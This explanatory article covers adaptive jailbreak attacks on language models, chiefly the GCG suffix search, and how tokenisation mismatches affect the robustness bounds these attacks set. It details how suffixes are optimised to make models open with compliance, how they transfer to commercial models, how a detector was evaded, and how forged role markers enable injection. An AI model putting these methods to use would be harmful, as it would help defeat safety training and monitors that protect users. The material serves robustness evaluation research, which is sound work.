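# Tokenisation-consistent adaptive attacks and the upper bounds they set on the robustness of defended language models

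## How language models read text and how suffix attacks search for it

Tokenisation turns text into tokens, the numbered units that a language model takes as input. Users type text and the system converts it for them, but many automated attacks skip this conversion. They search the token numbers directly for a sequence that makes the model do something its developers tried to prevent, and researchers report how often the search succeeds. This success rate applies to real attackers only if someone typing text can make the model receive the same tokens.

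This matters most when researchers use the figure to judge a defence. A defended model is a language model together with whatever its developers trained into it or placed around it to resist attack. Researchers can't try every possible input, so they attack the model as hard as they can and count the failures. Preferably they use an adaptive attack, which they design with knowledge of the defence. If the attack succeeds in 40 of 100 test cases, the defence can hold in at most 60. This upper bound applies only to an attacker who can submit those 40 inputs, and one who can only enter text may not be able to.

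### Encode and decode

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, describe a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives each token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. The system samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until some stopping rule ends the reply. The model works only with tokens, so a tokeniser converts the input text into tokens and the output tokens back into text.

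*Objective vs. Search* (2026) defines a tokeniser as a vocabulary with two functions, encode and decode. Encode splits a text into tokens from the vocabulary and returns their numbers, called token IDs. Decode looks up the characters that each token ID stands for and joins them in order.

Each token sequence decodes to one string, but a string can have several encodings. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) gives the example of a vocabulary containing d, o, g, do and og. The word "dog" can then be split into do and g, into d and og, or into its three letters. An encoder needs a rule for choosing one of these splits. It could choose the split with the fewest tokens, a rule that *Tokenisation over Bounded Alphabets is Hard* (2025) analyses, but the two-token splits of "dog" would tie. Most language models use byte-pair encoding instead.

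Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted byte-pair encoding, a 1994 data compression algorithm, so that a translation model with a fixed vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data. Training the tokeniser starts with a vocabulary of single characters. The algorithm counts all neighbouring pairs of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps as many times as the designer chooses. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary and one rule to an ordered list of merges.

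To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the learned merges. A toy table with two rules is enough to see this:

- Rule 1: a + b gives ab.
- Rule 2: ab + c gives abc.

The vocabulary has five entries, with example IDs a = 0, b = 1, c = 2, ab = 3 and abc = 4. Encoding the text "abc" goes as follows.

| Stage | Tokens | Token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Split into characters | a, b, c | 0, 1, 2 |
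| Apply rule 1 | ab, c | 3, 2 |
| Apply rule 2 | abc | 4 |

Encode returns the single ID 4. The two intermediate rows are valid token sequences that decode to "abc", but encode never returns them for that text.

The same mechanism works on real words. From a dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues learn merges that produce "low" and a word-final "er". "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but the merges encode it as "low" followed by "er". For efficiency, their version never merges across a word boundary.

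When encode is deterministic, as it is here, it returns one token sequence for each text, which *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls the canonical tokenisation of that text. For "abc" it is the sequence with the single ID 4. Encoding a text and then decoding the result normally gives back the same text, and *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) calls a tokeniser exact when this holds for every text. A tokeniser that put everything into lower case would not be exact. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves that, with an exact tokeniser, decoding a sequence of token IDs and encoding the result gives back the original IDs only when the sequence was canonical. In the toy table, for example, decoding and re-encoding the sequence 3, 2 gives 4.

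### The template around the user's text

A chat model receives the user's message as part of a longer string. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* describes how this string is built. The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template joins the messages into one string, adding markers that show where each message begins or ends and which role it belongs to, and the tokeniser encodes the result. Many of the markers are control tokens, vocabulary entries that developers reserve for structure. Most templates also add a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message, since it only continues sequences.

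Chat formats differ even between models that share a base model. Hugging Face compares two chat models that different teams fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One template puts an opening and a closing instruction marker around each user message, while the other puts the name of the role before every message. Each model performs far worse with the wrong markers. Even a duplicate start-of-text token often hurts performance. Some tokenisers add this token automatically, so the model receives two if the template has already supplied one.

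The user therefore controls only the middle of a longer string, but can try to imitate the text that somebody else wrote on both sides. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports a test in which a forged user turn, planted inside ordinary input, succeeded 99.9 percent of the time under standard tokenisation. It still succeeded 92.8 percent of the time when the tokeniser stopped typed text from producing the real control token, so most of the effect came from text that only looks like a boundary.

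### Attacks, defences and the success rate

A jailbreak, roughly as Robey (2024) describes it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, is a prompt that a user designs to get objectionable content out of a model that would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The planted request may be harmless, so Pandya and colleagues distinguish defences against injection from the safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests.

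Developers defend against both in several ways.

- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on suitable examples, so that the resistance sits in the model's weights; StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, work like this.
- Filters are separate checks that inspect the input or the output and block whatever looks like an attack, for instance text so improbable that no person is likely to have written it.
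- Prompting defences add instructions or markings to the input that help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text.
- Input transformations change the text before the model receives it, by paraphrasing it or, as in the SmoothLLM defence that Robey presents, by randomising it, in the hope that a finely tuned attack string will not survive the change.

A paraphraser takes text and returns text, so an attack that exists only as a list of token IDs must be decoded before the paraphraser can process it.

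The standard measure of an attack's effectiveness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack produces the intended behaviour. If an attack on 100 harmful requests gets a compliant answer to 56 of them, the ASR is 56 percent. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as a compliant answer. Early work often used a list of phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so even gibberish could count as a success. Later studies tend to have another language model judge the reply, as Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) did with GPT-4 in *Beyond Suffixes*.

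The number of tries also affects the ASR. Eddoubi and colleagues report ASR@k, which counts a test case as a success if at least one of k variants of the attack works. Against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, attack tokens that they optimised to go before the request succeeded 83 percent of the time in that position. When the same tokens could go either before or after the request, and one success out of the two was enough, the rate rose to 99 percent against the same model. An ASR therefore depends on the judge, the number of tries and the set of inputs that the attacker may submit, and published tables tend to be least explicit about which inputs are allowed.

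### One step of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack that most later work starts from, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the suffix, to the user's message. The suffix begins as filler, and GCG improves it one substitution at a time. This requires the model's weights because GCG computes gradients through them.

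The search needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues base it on the probability that the reply opens with a sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the thing requested. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue. They target only the opening because a request has many possible answers, and the model may produce a different one more easily than the exact one chosen as the target. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix optimised for "Sure" alone might lead the model to answer a different question.

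Write $x_{1:n}$ for the whole input in tokens, template and suffix included, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}),$$

where the probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. With natural logarithms, an opening that has a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. If a substitution doubles the probability to 0.2, the loss falls to about 1.6.

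An exhaustive search for the single token change that most lowers the loss would try every token at every position of the suffix. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which Pandya and colleagues take as typical, and a suffix of 20 tokens, each substitution would require two million runs of the model. Searching all suffixes of that length is infeasible, since there are $100{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{100}$. GCG uses the gradient to reduce the work, in four stages.

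A vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary represents the token at each position, with a 1 for that token and 0s elsewhere. The model turns this vector into its internal representation by multiplication, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry, including the zeros. These derivatives form the gradient, and each one estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token took over the position. A single backward pass through the model computes the estimates for all tokens at all positions.

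For each position, GCG uses the derivatives to estimate how much each token would lower the loss, then shortlists the $k$ tokens with the largest estimated fall. The original experiments used $k = 256$, so 20 positions gave a pool of 5,120 possible substitutions.

The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how replacing a token will change the loss, because a derivative describes tiny changes and a replacement is a discrete jump. GCG therefore draws a random sample of candidates from the pool (512 in the original setting), each differing from the current suffix in one token, and runs the model on each to get its true loss.

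**Choice.** The candidate with the lowest true loss becomes the new suffix, and the next step starts from it. The algorithm as Zou and colleagues write it does not compare this candidate with the old suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

They ran 500 such steps, or 256,000 exact evaluations for one suffix. These settings (20 tokens, 512 candidates a step, 500 steps) date from 2023. Other papers, including *Baseline Defenses*, adopted them as defaults, but they don't limit how much compute an attacker can use.

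An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also combined gradients with exact evaluation, but it chose one position before each step and tried replacements only there, while GCG draws candidates from all positions at once. With the same number of evaluations per step, AutoPrompt got Vicuna to output an exact harmful string in 25 percent of cases and GCG in 88 percent. On Meta's Llama-2 chat model, the figures were 3 and 57 percent. For harmful requests, where any real attempt to comply counted as success, GCG with a separate suffix for each request reached 99 percent on Vicuna and 56 percent on Llama-2. Eddoubi and colleagues later measured 40 percent for standard GCG on Llama-2. They used a different sample of requests and a different judge, so the gap between 56 and 40 percent gives some idea of how much an ASR can vary for the same attack and model.

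Zou and colleagues also searched for one suffix that works on many requests. They summed the losses and gradients over 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The resulting suffix succeeded against Llama-2 on 84 percent of 100 requests not used in the search, and against Vicuna on 98 percent. They could combine several models in the same way only if the models shared a tokeniser, because gradients over different vocabularies cannot be added together.

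### From token IDs back to a string

GCG outputs a list of token IDs. A researcher with the model's weights can feed that list directly into the model and record a success. Someone attacking a hosted service has to decode the list and send a string, which the service inserts into its template before encoding the whole prompt by its own rules. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, stresses that hosted services hide the templating and encoding from users, and that some of the token sequences an attack finds cannot be produced by any text.

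Suppose that, with the toy table, the search settles on the tokens ab and c (IDs 3 and 2) because that pair gives the lowest loss. The attacker decodes them and sends "abc", which the model receives as the single token 4, an input the search never evaluated. GCG programs commonly guard against this by discarding candidates that change when decoded and re-encoded, a step that *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. However, they check the suffix alone, while the model always receives it together with other text.

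Splitting the same string into different tokens can change a model's response considerably. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) leaves the text of a prompt untouched and varies only how it is divided into tokens, and this alone recovers facts that developers had tried to edit out of a model. But a new split does not always stop an attack from working. The suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on Vicuna and a related open model also worked, as plain text, on commercial models that divide text quite differently. With several suffixes to try for each request, the ASR was 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent on GPT-4, though only 2.1 percent on Claude 2. Some attacks still work after being converted to text and tokenised again, while others fail. An ASR measured on token IDs does not distinguish between them, so it leaves open how well a defence would hold against attackers who can only type.

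## Which token sequences can text produce?

An attack has tokenisation consistency if the tokens it optimised are the tokens that the model receives at inference. Attack programs test for this with checks that cover more or less of the input. Write $s$ for the suffix in tokens and $x$ for the model's full input in tokens, template included. From loosest to strictest, the possible conditions are:

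1. The suffix check: the suffix passes the round-trip check on its own, so $\text{encode}(\text{decode}(s)) = s$.
2. The conversation check: the full input passes the round-trip check, so $\text{encode}(\text{decode}(x)) = x$.
3. Reachability: the attacker may type some text $t$ for which $\text{encode}(\text{template}(t)) = x$, where $\text{template}(t)$ is the whole string that the application builds around $t$.

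An attacker who can only type needs a reachable token sequence. The other two conditions rule out some of the sequences that typing can't produce.

Even the suffix check catches real mistakes. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokeniser splits into `p` and `enguin`. If a search produced `peng` and `uin` instead, the tokens would spell the same word, but `encode` never returns them for it.

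The suffix check can accept an input that the conversation check rejects. With the toy merge table from the previous section, the request "ab" (ID 3) and the suffix "c" (ID 2) each pass the round-trip check alone. Together they decode to "abc", which encodes to [4] instead of [3, 2].

Adding a toy template that puts a "c" after whatever the user types shows that a sequence can pass the conversation check without being reachable. The sequence with only ID 3 decodes to "ab" and encodes back to 3, so it passes the check. But every string this application builds ends in "c", so no typed text produces that sequence. If the user types "ab", the model receives ID 4, a single token containing two letters from the user and one from the template. That input is reachable, but a search that holds the template's tokens fixed and varies only the user's tokens will never try it.

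Conversely, every reachable sequence is canonical, so it passes the conversation check if the tokeniser is exact. Exactness also makes reachability easy to test, because $\text{decode}(x)$ is the only string that can produce $x$. An evaluator can decode $x$, remove the template's fixed text from both ends, pass the rest through the application's template and tokeniser, and compare the result with $x$.

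*AdversariaLLM* calls its check on the whole conversation "reachability". The two conditions agree if $x$ decodes to a string that the template can build from a permitted message.

### Merges across a join

A boundary merge is a token that forms across the join between two pieces of text that the attack tokenised separately. An attack suffix usually has two such joins, one with the request before it and one with the template text after it. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* uses GPT-2's tokeniser to give short examples of what can happen when separate tokens are placed next to each other.

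| Tokens side by side | What encode returns for the same text |
|---|---|
| th, x | th, x |
| t, he | the |
| tha, n, ks | thanks |
| Th, ing | T, hing |
| Th, inging | T, hing, ing |

The tokens in the first row stay the same after joining, and those in each of the next two rows merge into one token. `encode` replaces both `Th` and `ing`, because it splits the joined text one letter earlier. The last row becomes a longer token sequence. A boundary merge can therefore change tokens on both sides of the join and shift the position of every token after it.

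Programs that tokenise the pieces separately assume that this never happens. Robey writes the assumption out for a request $G$ and a suffix $S$:

$$\text{Tok}([G;S]) = [\text{Tok}(G);\text{Tok}(S)],$$

where Tok is encode and the square brackets join two strings or two token sequences. With $G$ = "ab" and $S$ = "c", the left side is 4 and the right side is 3, 2, so the equation is false in general. It holds when no merge crosses the join, as with th and x.

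Robey needs the equation to attack SmoothLLM, the defence that sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt to the model and follows the majority of the replies. GCG can't compute a gradient through the random sampling and the vote, so he tried averaging the loss over the altered copies as a differentiable substitute. But SmoothLLM alters characters, and copies with different characters often split into different numbers of tokens. Each copy's gradient has one row per suffix token, so GCG can't add the gradients when the token counts differ, which happened within several steps. Robey therefore alters tokens instead of characters, which keeps their number fixed, and to do this he splits the encoded prompt into a request part and a suffix part.

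The substitute loss may thus describe inputs that SmoothLLM would never pass to the model. This makes the search less efficient but doesn't by itself make a reported success false, since the loss only guides the search. The ASR would be wrong if the evaluator also fed the final suffix to the model as tokens. The thesis also assumes that decoding exactly reverses encoding, which is true only of canonical sequences.

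### Checking neighbouring pairs

Encoding the full conversation for every candidate in a GCG step repeats a lot of work, since each candidate changes only one token. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* proves that, under byte-pair encoding, a token sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so candidates can be checked without re-encoding the full conversation.

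The five tokens in the toy table form 25 ordered pairs, and only 0, 1 (a followed by b) and 3, 2 (ab followed by c) fail the round-trip check. Any sequence that contains neither pair is therefore canonical. For example, 2, 3, 3 decodes to "cabab", which encodes back to the same sequence.

The proof uses the fact that the encoder merges only neighbours. Suppose a sequence has three parts (left, middle and right), with at least one token in the middle, and that left and middle together are canonical, as are middle and right together. If a merge crossed a boundary when the encoder processed the text of all three, say between left and middle, the first such merge would have the highest priority of all the merges available at that moment. It would also happen when the encoder processed left and middle alone, so those two together would not be canonical, which contradicts the assumption. No merge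 therefore crosses either boundary, and the whole sequence is canonical. Adding one token at a time extends the argument to sequences of any length.

Replacing a token in the middle of a suffix creates only two new adjacent pairs, one on each side of the new token, so a search that starts from a canonical sequence needs to check only those two. At either end of the suffix, one of the pairs includes a token from the request or the template, so the same test also covers merges across the boundary.

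The paper also speeds up the test of a single pair. Merges build each token out of smaller pieces, and only the pieces at the right-hand edge of the first token and the left-hand edge of the second can end up next to each other. The pair fails if the merge list would join two of these pieces before the merges that built the original tokens. This test avoids storing the answer for every pair, which would be impractical because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has nearly 2.5 billion permissible pairs.

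Most token pairs are permissible, but the share of sequences that are canonical shrinks exponentially with length. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, a random sequence of 20 tokens would be canonical 83 percent of the time, and one of 200 tokens 14 percent of the time.

The theorem applies only if the encoder performs a fixed list of merges in order of priority until none is left, nothing splits the text beforehand, and each vocabulary entry encodes to itself. It doesn't cover other kinds of tokeniser, such as those that always take the longest matching entry. Common byte-pair tokenisers don't meet the conditions either.

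GPT-2 and many later models have a pre-tokeniser, which cuts the text into pieces such as words and punctuation before merging starts, so merges happen only within a piece. GPT-2's pre-tokeniser normally makes a possessive 's its own piece. After "Inc.", however, it groups the apostrophe with the full stop and leaves the s by itself, which the paper describes as probably unintended. Whether the apostrophe can merge with the s therefore depends on the character before the pair. If that character is a punctuation mark that has no merge with the apostrophe, typed text produces the apostrophe and the s as separate tokens, and the pair test wrongly rejects them. A suffix that begins with these two tokens would also fail the suffix check, even though the full input passes the conversation check. This can't happen with plain byte-pair encoding, because every stretch of a canonical sequence is itself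 canonical.

Llama 3's tokeniser also departs from the theorem through what *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) calls merge skipping. If a whole piece matches a vocabulary entry, the encoder returns that entry without running the merges, and some entries can be produced only this way. A pair test built on the merge list wrongly rejects those entries. It also wrongly accepts the smaller tokens that the merges would have produced, which the encoder never returns when that text is a whole piece. Wrong rejections only remove some of the attacker's candidates, but wrong acceptances admit token sequences that no text can produce, so the attack's final result still has to be checked with the real tokeniser.

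### Vocabulary entries that no text produces

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested the vocabularies of many open models for tokens that the tokeniser never produces when encoding text. They decoded each token to a string, encoded that string, and checked whether the original ID came back. Tokens usually fail this test because of configuration errors or conflicts between entries produced by training and entries added by hand.

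Some unreachable tokens are harmless duplicates. The tokenisers of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families have a token for every possible byte, including the bytes for ordinary letters, although each letter already has its own token. Encode returns the letter token, so the byte token is unreachable. In OLMo, an open research model, more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks were unreachable.

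Gemma and Yi had special tokens for HTML tags, but typing a tag didn't produce its token because the pre-tokeniser split the tag into pieces first. Gemma's developers released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem, and Yi's developers advised against using the "fast" version of their tokeniser. The same text can therefore produce different tokens in different versions of a tokeniser, so an evaluator has to use the version that the service runs.

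Purason and colleagues explain why testing a token in isolation can show that no text produces it. If a token appeared anywhere in an encoded text, the merges that formed it would have acted only on the characters inside it, and the same merges would form it from those characters alone. Therefore, no text can produce a token that doesn't encode to itself, unless merge skipping produces it. Passing the test doesn't prove that text can produce the token, because the pre-tokeniser may never output a piece that contains it.

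They also found a common way of creating unreachable entries. To adapt a model to a new language, developers often train a second tokeniser on text in that language and append its entries to the old vocabulary. But the old merges still run first. If they turn "information" into "inform" and "ation", the new entries "infor" and "mation" are never used for that word. Across four models and averaged over 70 languages, between 3.6 and 10.5 percent of the added entries were unreachable through merges. For Llama 3 with 32,000 added entries, 10.2 percent were unreachable, or about 3,300 entries. Continuing the original tokeniser's training on the new text left no added entries unreachable.

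Some IDs don't stand for any text. *From Where Words Come* (2026) notes that CodeGemma, a model for programming, has tokens reserved as unused, and that Qwen 2.5 Coder has embedding vectors, the model's internal representations of tokens, at positions beyond the end of its vocabulary. GCG's gradient covers these positions, so unless the program excludes them, GCG can select an ID that decode can't turn into a string.

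Unreachable tokens differ from glitch tokens, the main subject of Land and Bartolo's paper. Glitch tokens are those the model rarely or never saw in training, such as the one for the username SolidGoldMagikarp, and they can cause erratic output. A user can produce a glitch token by typing its text, so an attack that relies on one may be reachable.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, represents each character as one to four bytes. Many tokenisers work on these bytes, so a token can hold just part of a character. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* gives the example of the hugging-face emoji, which takes four bytes, the first three of which are not valid text on their own.

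Suppose a tokeniser has no larger token for this emoji and encodes it as four single-byte tokens. No single token or neighbouring pair decodes to text, so a pair test that works on strings would reject every pair. But typing the emoji produces the full sequence, so the test has to compare bytes instead.

Comparing bytes creates the opposite problem: it can accept a sequence that no text produces. The first three of those tokens decode to three bytes that encode back to the same tokens, so they pass a byte-level round-trip check without the fourth token. But no valid text contains those three bytes without a fourth byte. An evaluator who compares bytes therefore also needs to check that the full input decodes to valid UTF-8.

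Standard software makes this easy to overlook. Two widely used libraries, transformers and tiktoken, suppress decoding errors, and common ways to do this are to drop the invalid bytes or substitute a replacement symbol. If a researcher copies the decoded attack from the screen and sends it, the model may receive the replacement symbol's tokens instead. Some byte tokens can't appear in any valid text, whatever surrounds them. Land and Bartolo point to the hexadecimal byte values F5 to FF, which UTF-8 never uses. Some vocabularies contain exactly the 243 byte values that UTF-8 uses, while those with a token for every byte include the impossible ones.

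### What the application does to the message

Role markers are the clearest example of why the conversation check is not enough. If a template marks roles with control tokens, an attack can place another control token inside the user's part of $x$. Decoding turns that token into text, and a tokeniser that recognises control tokens in text turns it back into the same ID, so the check passes. Whether a user can insert a control token by typing its text depends on the service. Land and Bartolo found that some tokenisers accept control tokens in plain-text input, while elsewhere the application cleans the input first, so users cannot produce those tokens.

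If a template writes its role markers as ordinary text rather than control tokens, the user can type the same characters, and a rule that blocks control tokens won't stop them. The tokeniser also merges the marker's characters like any other text. The end of the user's message could therefore merge with the start of the next marker, and the model might not see the marker in its usual tokens.

Whitespace at the ends of a message causes a similar problem. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front. If a template strips whitespace from both ends, an attack whose first token begins with a space will reach the model with a different first token, and an attack that ends in a line break will lose it. The round-trip check can't detect this because it doesn't apply the template. *AdversariaLLM* lists whitespace misalignment among the tokenisation errors it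 corrects.

Unicode normalisation, which rewrites equivalent characters into one standard form, can have the same effect inside the tokeniser. One such form, NFKC, replaces the single joined "fi" character with the letters f and i. If an encoder applies NFKC before merging, no text can produce a token that contains the joined character. Such an encoder is not exact, and several typed texts can lead to the same $x$, so the evaluator has to start from a text and encode it to see which tokens result. When Purason and colleagues extend tokenisers from the common SentencePiece family, they avoid adding such tokens by applying NFKC to the training text first.

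Some templates insert the current date, so the full input $x$ that an attack finds one day is, strictly speaking, unreachable the next, even if the attacker types the same message. Anyone who repeats the test has to start again from the typed text, and the result may change with the date. *AdversariaLLM* stores the complete sequence of token IDs at every step, including the template, so researchers can trace such a difference to its source.

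## When does a successful attack bound robustness, and what does a tokenisation mismatch do to the bound?

A successful attack is one input that got past a defence, but robustness depends on every input the assumed attacker can submit, including those nobody has tried. These inputs form the feasible set, and the robust rate is the share of test cases in which none of them succeeds. If the attacker can only type, the feasible set contains the inputs whose token sequences are reachable. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) define the same set in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* and call its members admissible.

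Number the test cases from 1 to $n$, and let $F_i$ be the feasible set for case $i$. Write $b_i(x) = 1$ if the input $x$ makes the defended model produce the behaviour that case $i$ tests for, and $b_i(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. The robust rate is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x \in F_i} b_i(x).$$

The maximum is 1 as soon as one feasible input succeeds, so a case counts as robust only if every feasible input fails. An attack submits only one input $a_i$ for each case, and as long as $a_i$ belongs to $F_i$, $b_i(a_i)$ can't be larger than the maximum over the whole of $F_i$. Averaging over the cases gives $\text{ASR} \le 1 - R$, which rearranges to

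$$R \le 1 - \text{ASR}.$$

A weak attack still gives a valid upper bound on robustness, but not a useful one. If the ASR is 0 percent, the robust rate is at most 100 percent, which was known before the test. GCG had a reported ASR of 0 percent in some settings against JBShield, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) changed GCG's loss so that the search also optimised for evading the detector, and the ASR rose to as much as 53.4 percent. The stronger attack lowered the bound from 100 percent to as low as 46.6 percent.

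The robust rate depends on whether a successful input exists, not on how hard it is to find. An evaluator may therefore search with the model's weights and the defence's source code even if the assumed attacker has neither, provided the attacker could submit the result, since anyone can paste in a working suffix once it is published. It also follows that a low robust rate doesn't mean most attackers get through. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used full access to reduce the robust rate of most of the non-random defences they tested to nearly 0 percent, but they note that practical attackers usually know less and that the defences may still be useful against them.

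### Several attacks on the same defence

A case is not robust if any attack breaks it, so the best bound comes from the union of the cases that all the attacks break. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sets of cases broken by $m$ feasible attacks, then

$$R \le 1 - \frac{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_m|}{n}.$$

Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 cases and another breaks 30, including 15 that the first also breaks. Together they break 55, so the robust rate is at most 45 percent. Someone who sees only the two success rates knows that the attacks together break between 40 and 70 cases, so the tightest upper bound they can claim is the 60 percent set by the better attack. Evaluators who publish the outcome of every case let others count how many cases the attacks break together.

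Chen and colleagues tried six attacks on Vicuna with a filter that blocks improbable text, and prepared all six without access to the filter. On the same 50 requests, the model refused 72, 24, 96, 52, 66 and 98 percent. The second attack alone lowers the upper bound on robustness to 24 percent, although the average refusal rate is 68 percent. Counting a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeds on it would put the bound somewhere between 0 and 24 percent.

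Repeated runs of one attack also count as several attacks. In another of their tests, a gradient-based version of their attack broke 42, 82 and 4 percent of the same 50 requests with three random seeds. The mean of 42.7 percent describes how well the attack performs on a typical run. The bound on robustness should use the 82 percent, because those requests have successful inputs whether or not the other two runs found them.

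The bound also doesn't depend on how much compute an attack uses. Any success lowers it, even if the attack used a thousand times more compute than another, although comparing the two attacks fairly would require equal compute budgets.

### From the test cases to other requests

For the cases in the test, $1 - \text{ASR}$ has no sampling error. Developers usually also want to know about similar requests, and for those the test set is only a sample. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed count at a chosen confidence level. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, where the 95 percent interval is 41.7 to 58.3 percent.

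An upper bound on robustness uses only one end of such an interval. With 40 successes in 100 cases, the underlying success rate is at least 32 percent with 95 percent confidence, so the robust rate is at most 68 percent, rather than the observed 60 percent. With 50 successes in 50 cases, the robust rate is at most 6 percent. A small test can be enough when the attack almost always works. Smaller effects need more cases than many papers use. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found evaluations with as few as 40 prompts, often without an explanation of how the researchers chose them.

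The attacker may even tune the attack on the test cases, because the robust rate depends only on whether a feasible input succeeds for each case, and tuning can't create one. The measured success rate would, however, exaggerate how well the attack works on new requests.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and it assumes that the test cases come from the same population as the requests of interest. Common benchmarks consist mostly of short, single-turn English requests, many of them worded alike. An interval computed from them does not account for attackers who write in other languages or spread a request over a long conversation.

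### When the same input can fail and then succeed

The definition so far treats every input as either a success or a failure, but chat services usually sample their replies, so an input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. If each reply independently has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the probability that at least one of $k$ replies is harmful is $1 - (1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 2 percent, this probability is 33 percent after 20 tries and 87 percent after 100. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible reply some probability, so an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed on every case. Anyone reporting a robust rate for such a model therefore has to state how many tries the attacker gets.

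Many evaluations avoid this by using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. A greedy test can underestimate an attack's success against a service that samples, because it misses likely harmful replies other than the greedy one. It can also overestimate that success, because it counts prompts whose greedy reply is harmful even if most sampled replies are not. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percent.

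The ASR from a single try doesn't determine how fast it grows with more tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the success probability varies between cases with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit it to a small number of replies and use it to predict the ASR for many more. Three invented test sets with the same ASR on the first try show why the variation matters:

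| Success probability per reply | ASR, 1 try | ASR, 10 tries | ASR, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for a tenth of the cases, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Varies between cases, following a Beta(1, 9) distribution | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 10% for every case | 10% | 65% | over 99% |

In the middle row, the share of cases still unbroken after $k$ tries is $9/(9+k)$. After 100 tries, the robust rate is at most 90 percent in the first row and 8 percent in the middle row. Extra tries can only lower the robust rate, so a bound measured with ten tries also holds for attackers with more tries, but not for those with fewer.

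### What the bound assumes

The inequality follows only if every $a_i$ lies in the feasible set, because the success of an attack outside that set has no bearing on the maximum over it. An attack that uses unreachable tokens is infeasible. So is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, unless the service allows users to do this.

The attack also has to be tested on the same system whose robustness is in question. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, changing one setting at a time and counting the attack on a request as successful if any step produced a harmful reply.

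| Setting | ASR on 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Meta's template, weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, the difference between attack success rates of 71 and 77 percent could easily be chance, but the difference between 47 and 77 percent could not. The upper bound on robustness is 23 percent with the recommended template and 53 percent without the system message. The 53 percent bound doesn't apply to a model deployed with a system message, because each bound holds only for the configuration that was attacked.

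Batched generation can also change a model's output, although it is not supposed to. *AdversariaLLM* compared replies that Llama 3.1 generated in batches with those it generated one at a time, using greedy decoding for both. With the standard library code, the first 256 tokens matched in only 19 percent of cases. The paper's own toolbox raised this to 71 percent.

Finally, the bound can fail if the judge counts harmless replies as harmful, because $1 - \text{ASR}$ can then fall below the true robust rate. Missing a harmful reply only makes the bound looser, so an evaluator who needs a valid bound can concentrate on checking the successes by hand.

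This matters most for attacks with many tries, since each reply gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, independently of one another. If the evaluator judges a reply at each of 250 steps, an attack that never works would have an ASR of 92 percent.

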